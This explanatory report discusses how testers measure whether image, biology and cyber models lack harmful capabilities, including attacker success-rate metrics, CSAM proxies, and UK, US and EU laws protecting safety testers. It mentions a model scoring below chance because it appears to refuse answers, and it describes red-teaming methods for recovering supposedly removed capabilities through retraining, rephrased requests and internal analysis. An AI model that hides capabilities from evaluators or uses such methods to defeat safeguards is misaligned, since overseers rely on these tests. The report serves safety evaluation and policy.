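Creţu and colleagues measure what a model can do with a game in which an attacker wants a particular kind of image. The attacker may retrain the model first. The attacker then chooses a request and a random starting pattern, generates one image, and judges whether it shows what they wanted. The probability that the image shows what the attacker wanted is *r*.

If each attempt independently has probability *r* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The measure is the smallest *n* for which this chance is at least 0.95. For example, if *r* = 0.3, the measure is 9, because the chance of at least one success is about 0.942 after eight attempts and about 0.960 after nine.

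The number of attempts needed grows as *r* falls, but not fast enough to make a merely unreliable model safe. At *r* = 0.01, an attacker would need 299 attempts, which would take about 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose how long an attack should take, such as 20 years, and check whether the retraining and the attempts together would take that long. At ten seconds per attempt, 20 years is about 63 million attempts, so *r* would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, they think the retraining itself should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. None of the filtered models they tested came close to either standard.

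#### Weakness is easier to show than strength

A low count shows that a safeguard is weak, because an attacker needs only one method that works. A high count applies only to the methods that the testers tried. Testing cannot prove a model secure, because testers would have to try every possible request, starting pattern and way of retraining. Creţu and colleagues add that nobody understands image models well enough to prove security mathematically.

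Sample size also limits what a test can verify. In their test with an unfamiliar cartoon character, all of about 100 attempts failed. But a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. So the result can't rule out a success rate of nearly 3%, let alone one in 21 million.

The formula averages the success rate over many requests, but an attacker who finds a request that works well will use it again. The average can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

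Even an accurate count showing that many attempts are needed might not mean much for child sexual abuse material, because offenders may keep trying when an ordinary user would give up. Creţu and colleagues warn that offenders may share the cost of computing and may not mind waiting days for a result, since they might see this as less risky than obtaining real abuse images.

### Why the image combination is the hardest to test

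Making child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, usually with no exception for researchers testing whether a model can produce it. Most testers therefore can't try to generate it and have to use a proxy, such as an image of a child wearing glasses.

The only sure way to validate a proxy is to test the same models on both the proxy and the real material and compare the results, but the law forbids testing on the real material. A proxy closer to the real material wouldn't solve this problem. Creţu and colleagues note that a more complex proxy might also need a model trained on more data, since researchers can measure a filter's effect only if the unfiltered model can produce the proxy.

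Judging the results is difficult too. Creţu and colleagues' raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and sexual conduct is harder to define than glasses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident, and a stricter rule would have lowered the success rate and raised the number of attempts needed. They argue that the aim should be to stop a model from producing images that offenders would find useful, but this requires knowing what offenders look for, and the available research on that is old.

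Testers can instead check the components. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports Thorn's view that a model which can draw a child and a nude adult should be assumed capable of combining them. This rule is sensible for deciding that a model is unsafe, but less useful for declaring one safe, because a tester who fails to get either component may not have tried hard enough.

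### Laws on testing image models

#### The United Kingdom

In November 2025, UK developers could be criminally liable for creating child abuse material with AI, even during safety tests, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). The government argued in a memorandum to Parliament that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

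Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The defence can cover tests of whether someone built or adapted a model to make illegal material, and tests of whether a model could be used to make it. A developer of a general-purpose model needs the second kind of test.

The list includes making and possessing indecent images of children, creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and possessing extreme pornography. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of tools for generating child sexual abuse images. Hanson (2025) told the opposition about the wider version in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, testers could include AI developers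 and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online.

The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers gain a defence only after the minister has made the regulations and authorised those testers. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make it an offence to break the conditions. The scheme could eventually help people without an authorisation, because an authorised tester could compare a proxy with the real test and publish how well the two agree without releasing any images.

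The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence targets models optimised for this purpose. This offence was not yet in force when the testing power took effect.

Another new offence, in force since 29 June, covers making or supplying tools for generating intimate images of others. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person shown. This standard is more realistic than requiring proof that a model cannot make such images, because a developer can document its precautions but cannot test every request.

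#### The United States

Federal law did not protect testers when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Some states, such as Arkansas, had exempted adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow federal law that lets companies test their models without fear of prosecution.

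The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute testers who act in good faith, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise, as it could an executive order. Companies could make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for many of them.

Offenders could also abuse any exemption by posing as safety testers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. This would make abuse harder but exclude independent researchers, who have the least reason to report a flattering result.

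Pfefferkorn repeated the call in January 2026, after a scandal over sexual images from xAI's Grok. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that companies are afraid to test because current laws do not properly distinguish testers from malicious users. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* adds that she urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on a legal exemption.

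OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) asks states to protect good-faith safety research and testing. It also asks federal policymakers to clearly protect tests that involve generating images. Such a law would benefit OpenAI, but also anyone who wants better evidence about its models. The proposal would not protect negligent or reckless conduct.

Mithani reports that, for now, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group the federal government authorises to handle the material. When Thorn's detection models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from authorised partners. One engineer said Thorn would do more testing itself if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky.

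#### The European Union

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers have to keep both off the European market.

The ban gives providers a stronger reason to find out what their models can produce. Like developers elsewhere, they could break national law by testing directly for child sexual abuse material. Adult nudity is easier to test for, and a model that can't produce any nudity can't produce fake nude images of anyone.

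### Tests in biology and cybersecurity

Researchers can lawfully test both components in biology and cybersecurity. For viral proteins, they can use published laboratory measurements, so nobody has to make a virus.

A full test of the biological harm would be far more dangerous, because researchers would have to use the model to design a harmful virus and then build it. They therefore test only the model's skill. These tests are also proxies, but they at least measure the removed capability directly.

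In cybersecurity, testers can safely try the combination itself by asking a model to find a flaw in a copy of a program and exploit it on a computer they own. The setting is artificial, since the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 were small and had no human defenders. The results are still much closer to the real harm than a picture of a child in glasses is.

The best evidence that a capability is missing comes from comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. ESM3-open's developers had an unfiltered copy, but Evo 2's did not. An outsider can download and test either model, but would have to pay for a new training run to get an unfiltered copy of Evo 2.

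Outsiders depend more on the developer when a model is closed. They can test what it does for ordinary users, but they can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Researchers can lose their accounts even for ordinary testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers.

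### What a low score means

A model that does badly on a test may lack the capability, or it may have the capability and not show it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer may have trained the model to suppress what it knows. Barez and colleagues list five criteria that researchers use to judge unlearning:

| Criterion | What the tester asks |
|---|---|
| Generalisability | Does the model also fail when the same material appears in another form? |
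| Locality | Do its harmless abilities remain intact? |
| Efficiency | Does the method work with limited time and computing? |
| Robustness to attack | Can an attacker work out what was in the training data? |
| Robustness to relearning | Is the lost knowledge hard to restore? |

Checking generalisability catches failures that a weak test would miss, such as a model that no longer draws "a bird" but still draws a red bird. Checking locality avoids mistaking a broken model for a safe one, since a model that can hardly draw anything will also score well on a test for nudity.

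One kind of attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Outsiders could in principle use it to check a developer's claim about filtering, but according to Barez and colleagues, how to make the attack effective on large language models is an unsolved problem.

Barez and colleagues consider the standard measures useful for comparing methods but unsuitable where safety depends on the result. There are many ways to get knowledge out of a model, and a developer who concentrates on a few scores may miss some of them. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by making different requests, analysing a model's internal workings, or retraining it on a few examples. Barez and colleagues therefore want testers to actively try to defeat the removal.

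A score below chance, like the one after token inoculation, is a warning sign. It suggests that the model is refusing to answer, since a model that knew nothing would score near chance.

Recovering a capability in a relearning test doesn't prove that it was hidden all along. Further training taught one image model to draw a cartoon character it had never seen before. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem for facts but not for skills.

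### Checking a component or a combination

It is easier to verify that a component has been removed than that a combination has been blocked. If a developer claims that a model cannot draw children, one clear picture of a child disproves the claim, and the tester doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. If the developer claims to have blocked only the combination, the tester has to confirm that each component still works and that the model won't combine them, however the request is phrased. For child sexual abuse material, the tester can't lawfully try even one such request without special legal protection.

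Outsiders may find it easier to check whether a model can generate images of children than whether it can generate sexual content. Anyone can ask for a picture of a child at a playground, but asking for adult nudity may break the developer's rules for users and carries some legal risk if the person in the picture looks younger than 18. This is less of a problem for developers because they set their own rules, which is how Stability AI was able to test its models for adult nudity.

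In biology, a single component is easier to check than the combination, because published measurements already exist for many viral proteins. Cybersecurity is the exception, because a test such as the one Anthropic built from OSS-Fuzz scores finding a flaw and exploiting it in the same attempt, so checking the combination takes little more work than checking either skill alone.
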